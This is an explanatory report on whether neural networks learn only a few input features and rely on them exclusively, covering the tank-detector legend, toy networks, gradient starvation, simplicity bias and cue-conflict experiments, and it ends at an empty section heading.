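# Do neural networks learn only a few features and rely on them exclusively, and how can this be tested?

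## The claim and what it means to use a feature exclusively

Feature reliance is the dependence of a neural network's output on particular properties of its input. Most inputs have several properties that could lead to the right answer. A photograph of a leopard shows spots, a long tail, a yellowish coat and often dry grass in the background, and each of these would help a network identify the animal. On one view, each trained network learns only a few such properties and relies on them exclusively, even when others would have worked just as well. If that is right, a network can classify ordinary photographs accurately and still fail on a leopard in snow because it relied only on the grass.

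Most of the arguments and experiments concern networks that classify images, so the basic vocabulary comes from there.

### Classifiers, training and features

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "leopard" or "lorry". A neural network computes this label in layers. For an image, the first layer receives the pixel values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The last layer outputs a score for each label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. The numbers that the intermediate layers produce for a given input are the network's activations, and a single position in a layer is a unit, or neuron.

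Training sets the network's weights. It needs a collection of inputs with their correct labels (the training set) and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's scores are from those labels. A common loss turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because the loss depends only on the scores and the labels, two networks that give the same scores on the training set have the same loss, even if they respond to different things in the pictures.

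A feature is a property of the input that a network could respond to, such as a colour, an outline or the language of a text. Researchers who study the insides of networks often use the word for a part of the network instead. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current meanings of this kind: a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, an element of a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle, which is the part of the network, from the content, which is the thing in the world that the part stands for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses it. Under that definition every feature is in use,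 so nobody could ask whether a network ignores some of the features it has learned. That question requires the content sense, in which brightness is a feature of a photograph whether or not any network responds to it.

Different kinds of image features respond very differently to tests. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll et al., 2025) defines texture by repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, shape by contours and spatial arrangement, and colour as the chromatic information separate from both. A cat's fur is a texture that repeats over the whole animal, so any patch of the coat shows it, and plenty remains when one patch is hidden. An ear is a localised part, so covering one spot removes it. The cat's outline is a shape that depends on how distant parts of the picture are arranged, so no single patch contains it. Cutting the photograph into tiles and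 shuffling them preserves the fur but destroys the outline, and the ear survives if it falls inside one tile. (The paper classes parts as "local shape" and outlines as "global shape", so it would count the ear as shape too.) Other features, such as overall brightness, belong to the whole image and have no location.

### The tank detector

A decades-old story illustrates the claim. The US Army trains a network to spot camouflaged tanks, and the network passes its laboratory tests but fails in the field. Somebody finally notices that all the tank pictures were taken in one kind of weather. This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many contradictory versions of the story, traces it to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. In Fredkin's own account, given in *Detecting Tanks*, he listened to a talk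 about a tank-detecting network and suggested from the audience that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

A better documented case is a driving network that a researcher named Pomerleau built. According to Scientific American, the network went wrong at a bridge, and Pomerleau had to test its responses to many visual stimuli before he found that it was using the grass at the roadside to determine the direction of the road.

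In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman of the company Aligned AI tried to reproduce the tank story. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and of empty forests on dark days, then fine-tuned (further trained) an existing image network, CLIP ViT, on them. When they ranked 30 of the training pictures by the network's certainty that each showed a tank, the pictures with tanks separated cleanly from those without. They then ranked 30 pictures drawn at random from a second collection, in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated. The clean separation disappeared, and more pictures without a tank appeared on the tank side of the ranking. They concluded that the network was using brightness to classify the pictures, and added that "selecting a single feature to separate their training data" is a common problem for neural nets.

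That sentence is the strong form of the claim, and the demonstration only partly supports it. The authors built the data to produce the failure, so the demonstration shows that the failure can occur, but not how common it is. The same is true of another popular example, a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from dogs. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out that the classifier's makers trained it badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice the fault.

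Leask and colleagues also report that their own algorithm found a second feature that explained the labels, and that a classifier based on this feature sorted the second collection correctly. They show pictures but give no accuracy figures, and they left the method to a later paper. Taken at face value, the result means that the training pictures, perhaps with help from the unlabelled ones, contained enough information to separate tanks from trees. It doesn't show what the original network represented internally. There is some reason to doubt that this network had learned only brightness, because CLIP had already been trained on a huge number of captioned images before it was given the tank pictures. Its activations quite likely already distinguished military vehicles from woodland. If so, the network had learned much more than brightness, but its output depended on very little of what it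 had learned.

### Two claims in one

"Networks learn a few features and rely on them exclusively" combines two claims. The claim about learning is that only a few of the features that would predict the label are represented in the network's activations. The claim about use is that the output depends only on those few, so changing anything else does not affect it.

Either half of the claim can hold without the other. A network might carry information about fifty features in its intermediate layers but base its final score on only one. Another might learn only three features and need all three for every answer. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) raises the first possibility for networks whose answers follow texture, noting that shape may still be present in the intermediate layers even where it does not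 determine the output.

"Few" is also ambiguous, because it can mean at least three things: few features in the whole network, few for each class, or few for each image. A network with a thousand classes could use few features for each class and still use thousands overall. Suppose a network recognises some cats by their ears, in pictures where the coat is out of focus, and others by their fur, in pictures where the ears are out of frame. It uses one feature per image but two for the class. The tank detector example doesn't show these distinctions because it has only two classes and, supposedly, one feature between them. Anyone who extends the claim from that example to a large classifier has to say which count they mean.

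The number of features also depends on how finely researchers divide them. Fur could be one feature, or it could be hair length, hair direction and hair colour. Researchers also have to name the small set before the test. Every network uses only the features it uses, so if they can add to the set with each new finding, no result could disprove the claim of exclusive use.

### Predictive, represented, used

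Several properties of a feature are easy to run together, and most disputes about the claim turn on keeping them apart.

A feature is predictive if it carries information about the correct label in the training data. Whether a feature is predictive therefore depends only on the data. In Aligned AI's pictures, brightness and the presence of a tank were both predictive, and equally so if the bias was complete.

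A network represents a feature if someone can read the feature's value from the network's activations. It uses the feature if changing that value, with all else held fixed, changes the network's output. A network can represent a feature without using it. For example, a network could have a hidden unit that is active exactly when there is a tank in the picture, but a weight of zero from that unit to the output. The unit would show without error whether there is a tank, but it would have no effect on the output. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes use as a two-step process in which a network extracts a common representation for inputs that share a characteristic, and that representation then influences what the network does downstream. Later layers can collapse a distinction that earlier layers drew, so extracting a representation doesn't guarantee that it will have this influence.

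Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about a feature on a longer scale of six levels. At the first level, a decoder recovers information about the feature from the network's activations. At the second, the recovery is accurate. The third level identifies the direction that carries the feature, and the fourth shows that the network still behaves normally when a reconstruction replaces its activations. The fifth requires showing that an intervention on the feature itself changes the network's behaviour, and the sixth requires an account that predicts results it was not fitted to. A claim that the network uses a feature belongs at the fifth level, well above a claim that the feature can be decoded.

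A dominant feature determines the output when features indicate different answers, though other features still affect the score. Experimenters see dominance when they give a network a picture with, say, a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues disagree about what image networks rely on, but both insist that the dominant feature in such a test need not be the only one that matters on ordinary pictures.

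Features are redundant when any one of them is enough to produce the network's answer. They are the hardest case for testing, as simple arithmetic will show.

### Four small networks

Suppose four networks each compute a score from two features, *a* and *b*, and answer "tank" when the score exceeds 0.5. Feature *a* is "the picture is bright" and feature *b* is "there is a tank". Each is either present (1) or absent (0).

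- The single-feature network has the score *a*.
- The max network has the score max(*a*, *b*), the larger of the two.
- The min network has the score min(*a*, *b*), the smaller of the two.
- The weighted network has the score 0.9*a* + 0.1*b*.

A neural network can compute all of these. A very common non-linear function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With the ReLU, a network can compute max(*a*, *b*) as *a* + ReLU(*b* − *a*) and, for features that are 0 or 1, min(*a*, *b*) as ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1).

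| *a* (bright) | *b* (tank) | Single-feature | Max | Min | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A perfectly biased training set contains only the top and bottom rows (dark forests and bright tanks). The four networks give identical scores on those rows and therefore have identical losses, so the data cannot determine which one training produces. That must depend on something else, such as the starting weights or how the training procedure adjusts them.

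The middle rows distinguish some of the networks. Every network except min answers "tank" for a bright forest, and only max does for a dark tank. The single-feature and weighted networks give the same answer on every row, but only the single-feature network uses *a* exclusively. In the weighted network, *a* is dominant but *b* is still used, because adding a tank always raises the score by 0.1, though never enough to change the answer on these four inputs. The same can happen when the weights are nearly equal. A network with the score 0.51*a* + 0.49*b* also gives the same answers as one that uses only *a*, even though *b* has almost half the weight. Accuracy figures and lists of right and wrong answers therefore cannot be used to distinguish that network from one that ignores tanks.

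The two networks can give different labels if intermediate values are allowed. Let brightness be 0.48, a slightly dull day. The single-feature network scores 0.48 and outputs "no tank" whether or not there is a tank. The weighted network scores 0.432 without a tank and 0.532 with one, so its label depends on the tank. The minor feature determines the weighted network's label for any brightness between about 0.44 and 0.56. An experimenter who sees only labels, not scores, can still detect this by testing borderline cases.

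Every network scores 1 on a bright picture with a tank. The table gives the drop in each network's score when we remove features from that picture by setting them to 0.

| Network | Remove *a* | Remove *b* | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Max | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Min | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

In the max network, removing either feature alone does nothing, so testing one feature at a time identifies no important features, even though the score depends only on those two. In the min network, the same test overstates the effects. Removing either feature eliminates the full score, so the separate drops add up to 2 even though the score can fall by only 1. A useful check is to compare the drop from removing both features with the sum of the single drops. If the joint drop is larger, the features back each other up. If it is smaller, the network needs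 them together. If the two are equal, as they are for the single-feature and weighted networks, the effects add.

A network uses a feature if there is some input at which changing that feature alone changes the output. A test at a single starting point can miss this. For example, the max network uses *a* at (1, 0) and *b* at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) changing either feature alone has no effect. To show that the score depends exclusively on *a*, a test has to change *b* both with *a* present and with *a* absent. When *a* is present, changing *b* has no effect on the max network, so the test cannot distinguish it from the single-feature network. The same is true of the min network when *a* is absent.

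### Redundancy in real networks

The max network has the same structure as a case that philosophers of causation have long discussed. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) retells the example, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks arrive together, and the bottle shatters, as it would have if only one of them had thrown. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred, neither rock caused the bottle to shatter. Mueller argues that methods which remove one component of a network at a time will systematically miss such causes. He recommends searching over sets of components, and adding activity as well as removing it. The toy networks support this. Adding one feature at a time to a dark, empty forest reveals both features of the max network but neither feature of the min network, even though removing features easily revealed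 those.

Mueller also describes a variant in which Suzy's rock hits first, but Billy's would have had the same effect if hers had missed. Both variants fit the max network, depending on how it is written. In *a* + ReLU(*b* − *a*), *b* is a backup, because its hidden unit is inactive while *a* is present and switches on when *a* is removed, if *b* is present. In *a* + *b* − ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), both features contribute at the same time and another unit subtracts the excess. The two forms give the same scores for all inputs of 0 and 1, so no experiment on those inputs can distinguish them.

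How often this happens in practice is less clear. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls redundancy ubiquitous in neural networks and treats it as an interesting finding, since an experimenter can rerun the same input as often as needed with different causes removed. Mueller is more cautious. He says language models do contain backups that take over when another component fails, but that nobody had yet shown simultaneous redundancy in a large model when he wrote. He thinks several causes of one effect will often just add up, each making a measurable contribution, as in the weighted network. But he points out that researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some arbitrary threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the weighted network would be misclassified as a case of exclusive use.

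Redundancy among units is different from redundancy among features, and it does not count against exclusive use. A network with twenty interchangeable units for brightness and no others relies on brightness alone, even though removing any one of them changes little. *Ablation* means removing or overwriting part of a network's internal activity to see what changes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) ablated pairs of units in a small network that reads digits, and found pairs whose joint removal did more damage than the two single removals added together. In a language model, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) ablated a single unit that responds to the difference between function words ("the", "of") and content words, and the model's predictions moved by less than a thousandth of a nat, a unit of log-probability. The paper calls this "redundancy, not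 irrelevance". Training had spread the feature over many units, so the right test removes it from all of them together.

### What would count as evidence

The direct test of whether a network learns only a few features is to list the predictive features in advance and train a probe to read each one from the activations. Reading many of them successfully counts against the claim, provided that the probe does better than it would on an untrained network, since some features, such as brightness, are already present in the raw pixels. Failure supports the claim only weakly, because the probe may miss a feature that is present. Shi and colleagues work through a case in which a network stores two rare features in a single activation, one as a positive number and the other as a negative one. The best linear probe recovers only half of the variation in each feature, while a probe with a ReLU recovers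 nearly all of it as the features become rarer.

To refute the claim that a network relies exclusively on a stated set of features, an experimenter needs only one solid counterexample, a feature outside the set that changes the score when it is varied with all else fixed. To support the claim, the experimenter has to change the other predictive features one by one and together, with the favoured feature present and with it absent, and record scores as well as labels. Even then, the result applies only to the conditions tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that when removing a feature destroys a behaviour, the feature was necessary under the tested conditions, but another might compensate on different data. The most common test, covering part of an image and measuring the change in score, meets few of these requirements, and it has a further problem with textures because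 they are spread across the whole image.

The tank detector is a typical case in which the evidence is incomplete. It ranked bright forests on the tank side, and Leask and colleagues say that it failed on darker pictures of tanks. These results count against max and min, but they fit the single-feature network and the weighted network equally well. They therefore establish that brightness was dominant, but not that the network used it exclusively. Settling that would have required editing the tank out of a bright picture and a dark one, without changing the light, and comparing the raw scores before and after. If neither score changed, the network would not be responding to the tanks in those pictures, but even a drop from 1 to 0.9 for the bright picture would show that it was.

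## Why training might stop at a few features

All four of the small networks fit bright tanks and dark forests perfectly, so the data alone can't determine which one training produces. The best-known theory predicts a network close to the single-feature one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) explains this informally. If every picture of a cow contains grass, a network that responds to grass already classifies those pictures correctly, and the loss does very little to push it to learn about the cow.

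Training might stop at a few features because each example contributes a smaller gradient as the network fits it better. Some features reduce the error sooner than others. The slower features are learned from the same examples, so little gradient remains by the time they could contribute.

### The premises

The loss function makes the gradient from an example shrink as the network fits that example better. With two labels, the usual loss for one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the score for the correct label minus the score for the other label. The slope of this curve is −1/(1 + e^m), and its size is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. The gradient for any weight is this slope multiplied by the weight's effect on the margin, so the same effect produces a gradient about 75 times smaller at a margin of 5 than at a margin of 0. The slope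 never reaches zero, so it explains why learning slows down but not why it would stop.

A network may learn one feature faster than another for several reasons. The feature may be larger in the input, as the linear example below shows. It may also be more common. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for this case, in which the most frequent features of a class slow the learning of the rarer ones. Or the feature may be simpler. A feature that is 0 for one label and either +1 or −1 for the other is more complex, because no single threshold separates the labels, and examples with +1 and examples with −1 push the feature's weight in opposite directions. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) summarises earlier work on one-layer networks, where the gradients for a simple feature increase steadily while those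 for a complex one fluctuate. Researchers call the resulting preference for simple features simplicity bias.

*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a rival to the gradient descent explanation. In this account, networks with random weights already favour simple functions because of activation functions such as the ReLU. The preference would then exist before training starts, although a shrinking push could still help to preserve it.

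### Two features that always agree

A linear model with two weights can show how far the argument holds. The strong feature is +4 for one label and −4 for the other, and the weak feature is +1 and −1. Either feature alone always predicts the label correctly. The margin is 4*w*₁ + *w*₂, and both weights start at zero.

*w*₁ grows at the rate 4/(1 + e^m) and *w*₂ at the rate 1/(1 + e^m), so *w*₁ is always four times *w*₂. The strong feature is also four times as large in the input, so it contributes 16 times as much to the margin as the weak one. When the margin reaches 5, the strong feature accounts for 4.71 of it and the weak one for 0.29.

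| Change to the input | Margin | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 0.99 |
| Delete the weak feature | 4.71 | 0.99 |
| Delete the strong feature | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Reverse the weak feature | 4.41 | 0.99 |
| Reverse the strong feature | −4.41 | 0.01 |

As with the weighted network, an experimenter who reversed one feature at a time and recorded only labels would miss the weak feature, because the strong one outweighs it. Deleting the strong feature reveals the weak one, because the model still gives the correct label, though by a small margin.

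The shrinking push limits how much the weak feature contributes in absolute terms, but it does not create the imbalance, because the ratio stays at 16 to 1 throughout training. When the same model trains on the weak feature alone for the same length of time, that feature's contribution reaches 2.07, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.89. When the model trains on both features, the weak feature's contribution reaches only 0.29, about a seventh as much.

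The example also doesn't limit how many features the model uses. Each feature contributes in proportion to the square of its strength, so sixteen weak features would together contribute as much as the strong one, and the model would use all seventeen.

### Gradient starvation

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) worked out a similar trade-off for neural networks. They assume an extremely wide network in the lazy, or neural tangent kernel, regime, where training changes each weight so little that the network's score is almost a linear function of its weights.

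They start with a matrix that has one row per training example and one column per weight. Each entry is the derivative of the network's score on that example with respect to that weight, taken before training. They multiply each row by the example's label (+1 or −1) and use the singular value decomposition, **USV**ᵀ, to split the result into components, which they call features. Feature *j* has a strength *s*ⱼ, and example *i* contains an amount *u*ᵢⱼ of it. The network's response to the feature, *z*ⱼ, is the sum of the examples' margins, each multiplied by *u*ᵢⱼ.

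They also add weight decay, a penalty on large weights whose size is set by a number λ. At the minimum of the penalised loss,

*z*ⱼ = (*s*ⱼ² / λ) · Σᵢ *u*ᵢⱼ αᵢ,

where αᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(mᵢ)) is the push that example *i* still exerts. The response to a feature therefore depends on the square of its strength, as in the linear model, and on how badly the network still fits the examples that carry it.

Feature 1 starves feature 2 if raising *s*₁² lowers *z*₂ at the minimum. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens with two examples and two features when each example carries mostly one feature plus a small share δ of the other, and feature 1 is stronger. In the example that carries mostly feature 2, feature 1 supplies a little of the margin. If feature 1 becomes stronger, it supplies more of the margin, which reduces the push from that example and therefore the response to feature 2.

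This theorem ranks features and does not limit how many a network learns. It shows which way the weak response moves, but for small δ that response stays above zero. It also compares the end points of different training runs, and as *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* points out, the proof does not explicitly show gradients diminishing during training.

The theorem is also difficult to apply to colours and textures because the decomposition merges any properties that vary together across the training set. The two features of the linear example always appear in the same proportion, so they would count as a single feature. So would brightness and tanks in a perfectly biased set of photographs, and the theorem therefore cannot show which of the two a network trained on those photographs uses.

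Pezeshki and colleagues also ran a small experiment with an ordinary network of 500 hidden units. The inputs were points in a plane, and the two classes formed interlocking curves. When the curves overlapped horizontally, so that no straight line separated them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, opening a gap of 0.1 between the classes, the network separated them by the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

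Replacing the usual penalty on the weights with a penalty on the squared scores did bring the vertical coordinate back. In the linearised theory, this penalty gives every training example the same final margin, so a strong feature cannot give some examples much larger margins than others. The result is decent evidence that the training method had suppressed the vertical coordinate, since the data and the network were the same in both cases. However, the new penalty only helps when the training examples differ. In the linear example above, it acts on both weights in the same 4-to-1 proportion as the loss, so the contributions would stay at 16 to 1.

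### A case where one feature is provably enough

To show that a network uses only a few features, a theorem has to give the others a weight of exactly zero. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove such a result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Their assumptions about the data are as follows:

- There are two labels, and the input's coordinates vary independently of each other once the label is given.
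- One coordinate, *x*₁, separates the labels linearly: it is at least γ for one label and at most −γ for the other, with γ ≥ 1.
- No other coordinate separates the labels linearly. Each of them can be 0 for one label and both −1 and +1 for the other.
- At least one of these other coordinates still predicts the label perfectly, but only through a non-linear rule.

The network must be infinitely wide, and its starting weights must be in the "rich" regime, where the hidden units change substantially during training. An earlier theorem by Chizat and Bach shows that if training converges under these conditions, it converges to the network with the largest possible worst-case margin for a fixed amount of weight. Morwani and colleagues prove that this network is unique and find it explicitly. Written out, its score is

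*f*(*x*) = [ReLU(1 + γ*x*₁) − ReLU(1 − γ*x*₁)] / (4√(1 + γ²)).

The score depends only on *x*₁. Even if there were a million other coordinates, each sufficient to classify every example, changing them all would not change the score. Within its assumptions, the result therefore shows complete reliance on one feature, which this report calls exclusive use.

However, the theorem depends heavily on its assumptions, including that only one coordinate is linearly separable. When two are, as in the linear example, the theorem doesn't apply, and the linear model, at least, uses both. So the result supports the claim that a simple feature can exclude complex ones, but not that one simple feature excludes another.

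Morwani and colleagues also prove a theorem for the lazy regime, on a much more specialised dataset. They show only that the predicted label stays the same when the other coordinates change. The score may still change, so the theorem establishes dominance but not exclusive use.

To see whether anything similar happens with photographs, the researchers took a ResNet-50, a standard image network, already trained on the ImageNet collection. Keeping its weights fixed, they trained a new one-hidden-layer network on its 2,048 output activations, then looked for a small set of directions in those activations that determined the new network's answer. To test these directions, they combined the activations from two images, taking the part along the chosen directions from the first and the rest from the second, and compared the network's output with its output for the first image alone. Finally, they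 trained another network on the activations with the chosen directions removed.

| Images | Directions kept | Labels that changed | Change in scores | Accuracy, first network | Accuracy, network trained on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 6% | 29% | 93.4% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 12% | 34% | 79.7% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 7% | 25% | 90.3% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet | 150 | 13% | 16% | 72.0% | 69.6% |

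The last column shows that the first network left much of the predictive information largely unused. But the scores changed by 16% to 34%, so the rest of the activations still had some influence. A single direction can also combine several features, as in the linear model above, which responds only to the direction (4, 1) in its input but uses two features. A direction in the activations of a ResNet-50 could likewise combine fur, ears and background, so these figures are weak evidence of how many properties of a photograph the network uses.

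### One view per class

Averaging the scores of several networks usually improves accuracy, even when the networks have the same design and training data and differ only in their random starting weights. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) propose that this happens because each network learns only some of the available features, and which ones it learns depends on chance.

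A view is a feature that is normally enough on its own to identify an object's class. A car's views include its headlights, wheels and windows, though a photograph from the front may hide the wheels. One thought experiment has two classes with two views each. Both views of the correct class appear in 80% of the pictures, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the remaining 10%.

A network quickly learns one view for each class. This is enough to classify 90% of the training pictures with a large margin, so those pictures then barely change the weights. The remaining 10% contain only the view that the network missed. There are too few of them for the network to learn that view, so it memorises them instead, for example by their random noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training set and 90% on new pictures.

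The formal theorem covers data with many classes, each with two views, and a two-layer network that applies the same units to many patches of the input. It shows that the trained network learns only one view of almost every class. If μ is the share of pictures with only one strong view, the network's error on new pictures is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. Averaging enough independently trained networks reduces the error to at most 0.001μ, because together they have learned both views of each class.

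The theorem replaces the ReLU with a smoothed version, which helps explain why one view dominates so completely. For small inputs, this function grows as the fourth power of the input, so its slope grows as the cube. A hidden unit that happens to start out twice as closely aligned with one view as with another is therefore pushed eight times as hard towards the first, and the lead widens during training. If the lead is large enough by the time the images stop producing much gradient, the network has barely begun to learn the other view. In the linear model, by contrast, the ratio between the two features never changes.

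The theorem limits the number of features per class, so a network with a thousand classes would still learn about a thousand views in total, which is more than a few. It also assumes that the views are orthogonal (they do not overlap as directions in the input), that they sit in separate patches, and that *k* is very large. Textures that cover a whole animal fit these assumptions less well than headlights do.

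Allen-Zhu and Li support the theory with experiments on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. Single networks of one type reached 76.4% accuracy on average, and averaging the scores of ten of them gave 81.1%. Training all ten jointly as one large network gave only 73.2%, so the benefit did not come from size. They then used knowledge distillation, training a single network to reproduce the averaged scores instead of the plain labels. That network reached 79.0%.

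The distillation result matters most here because it indicates that a network of the original size can hold more than it learns from labels alone, so capacity is not what limits it. In the theory, training on the averaged scores works because a picture of one class can contain a faint trace of a view from another, such as a car headlight that looks a little like a cat's eye. The averaged networks give "cat" a small score for that trace. A network that has learned only a different view of cats gives it none, so it has to learn the missing view to match the averaged scores. Pictures it already classifies correctly therefore contribute to training again. However, the experiment measures accuracy and does not show which features the network learned. Averaging also removed only about a fifth of the errors, whereas in the theorem it removes nearly all of them. Real networks clearly make many errors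 that have nothing to do with missing views.

### When one feature is not enough

The premises all assume that the first feature fits nearly every example. Suppose instead that the strong feature in the linear example points to the wrong label in one example out of ten, while the weak feature is always right. As long as the strong feature outweighs the weak one, the model gets those examples wrong, and each of them pushes with a force of at least 0.5 to raise the weak feature's weight and lower the strong one's. With enough training, the strong feature's contribution settles at ½ ln 9 (about 1.1), while the weak feature's keeps growing. If the strong feature fails in only one example out of a hundred, its contribution settles at about 2.3, and the weak feature's still overtakes it.

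This agrees with the curved boundary that Pezeshki and colleagues found when no straight line could separate the classes. It seems to conflict with the theory of Allen-Zhu and Li, where a tenth of the pictures remain unfitted and the network learns nothing new from them. The results differ because their network can memorise individual examples. A linear model with two weights has no spare weights for this, so it can reduce its errors only by using the other feature. A large network will learn the second feature only if that is easier than memorising the exceptions, which should depend on how many there are.

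*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) turns this idea into a quantitative theory. It treats learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description consists of the model, which takes a fixed number of bits *L*, and the corrections needed where the model is unsure or wrong, which take an average of *c* bits per example. For *N* examples, the total is *L* + *Nc* bits.

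Suppose, for illustration, that a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.5 bits to specify each label, while a rule based on shape takes 1,000 bits, plus 0.2 bits per label. The colour rule gives the shorter total description up to 3,000 examples, and the shape rule does after that. If two features predict the labels equally well, the simpler one gives the shorter description however much data there is, so a million more photographs of tanks in sunshine would not teach a network to recognise tanks.

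To test the theory, Marty and colleagues made images of handwritten digits and trained networks to classify each digit as small or large. The digit's shape, its colour and a small watermark at the edge of the image all predicted the answer. The colour was easy to learn but unreliable. The watermark was a very good predictor, but using it meant learning an arbitrary set of patterns. The researchers varied the amount of training data and measured how much the networks relied on each feature by shuffling it among the test images and recording the loss of accuracy.

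Networks relied mainly on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more. In the watermark experiments, they switched from shape to the watermark as the amount of data increased. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

That fit is impressive, but the researchers estimated the length of each rule from how quickly networks learned that feature when it was the only useful one. The theory therefore predicts how features will compete from measurements of each feature alone, but does not explain why some features are easy for networks to learn.

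The result gives mixed support to the claim that networks rely exclusively on a few features. The preferred feature depends on the amount of data, so it is not a fixed property of the network. In the theory, the best model switches abruptly from one feature to another, but only because Marty and colleagues compared models that each use a separate set of features. The trained networks switched gradually and used two features at once around the switching point. The compression account therefore predicts which feature will rank first but does not limit how many a network can use.

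### Features that predict nothing

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Contamination* that networks can learn features that have no relation to the label, which they would not do if they learned only what they needed to reduce the loss. In their model of the data, each input is a sum of many "core" features, whose sign depends on the label, and many "background" features, which are independent of it. The core features are enough to classify every input.

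A two-layer ReLU network nevertheless learns both kinds, because after some training many hidden units respond almost exclusively to one class. Suppose a background feature averages 0.5 in both classes, and a unit is active for every example of class A and none of class B. A ReLU unit passes on a gradient only when it is active, so the class A examples increase the unit's weight on the background feature in proportion to 0.5, while the class B examples leave it unchanged. In a linear network every unit is always active, so the two classes push the weight equally hard in opposite directions and it barely grows, as Zhang and colleagues also prove.

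The background features also affect the output. The trained network has almost no loss on inputs like those in the training set, but the loss becomes large when the background features change sign, even though the core features are as informative as before. By the definition used here, the network uses features that were never predictive.

The proof uses a loss whose gradient is exactly zero once an example's margin reaches 1, so the gradient vanishes more completely than with the usual loss. The network still isn't limited to a few features, because the core and background features grow at the same time, and a vanishing gradient excludes only features that haven't developed by then. The one-hidden-layer theorem and the multi-view theorem both describe data in which one feature gets well ahead of the others. Whether photographs are like that is an empirical question.

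The evidence from larger networks is suggestive but limited. Zhang and colleagues added red pixels around small photographs, whose intensity was unrelated to the label, and trained a ResNet on the results. Pictures of what its units responded to differed markedly in colour from those of a ResNet trained on the original photographs. This suggests that the network had learned the irrelevant red, but the pictures do not measure how much the red affected its answers.

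## Experiments in which two features compete

Researchers can test whether training stops at a few features by building datasets in which they know every predictive feature. In the usual design, two features each predict the label in the training data, so a network could use either one or both. For example, every training text in one class might be Spanish and contain computer code, while every text in the other class is English prose. They then test the network on inputs that have only one of the two features, such as Spanish prose.

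### Randomising a feature and setting features in conflict

To randomise a feature, an experimenter replaces its value in each test input with the value from another randomly chosen input and leaves everything else unchanged. The feature then carries no information about the label, so any loss of accuracy shows that the network relied on it. In a cue conflict, the experimenter makes the two features point to different labels and identifies the dominant feature from the label the network gives.

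*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) uses a version of the conflict test, reversing a cue to see whether a network relies on a correlation from its training data. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) scores networks separately on images where object and texture disagree and on images where one of the two is weakened or missing.

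The four small networks show what each test can detect. As before, *a* is brightness, *b* is the presence of a tank, and the test set is half bright tanks and half dark forests. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen tank picture has a higher score than a randomly chosen forest picture, with ties counting as half.

| Network | Accuracy after randomising *a* | Accuracy after randomising *b* | AUC after randomising *a* | Answers when *a* and *b* conflict |
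|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | 50% | 100% | 0.50 | Always match *a* |
| Max | 75% | 75% | 0.75 | Always "tank" |
| Min | 75% | 75% | 0.75 | Always "no tank" |
| Weighted | 50% | 100% | 0.75 | Always match *a* |

Randomising the features shows that the max network uses both, because it puts tanks into some of the dark forests. Deleting the features one at a time from a bright tank picture did not show this. Only AUC distinguishes the weighted network from the single-feature one. When two pictures are equally bright but only one contains a tank, the weighted network gives that one a higher score, while the single-feature network gives both the same score.

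### A digit above a photograph

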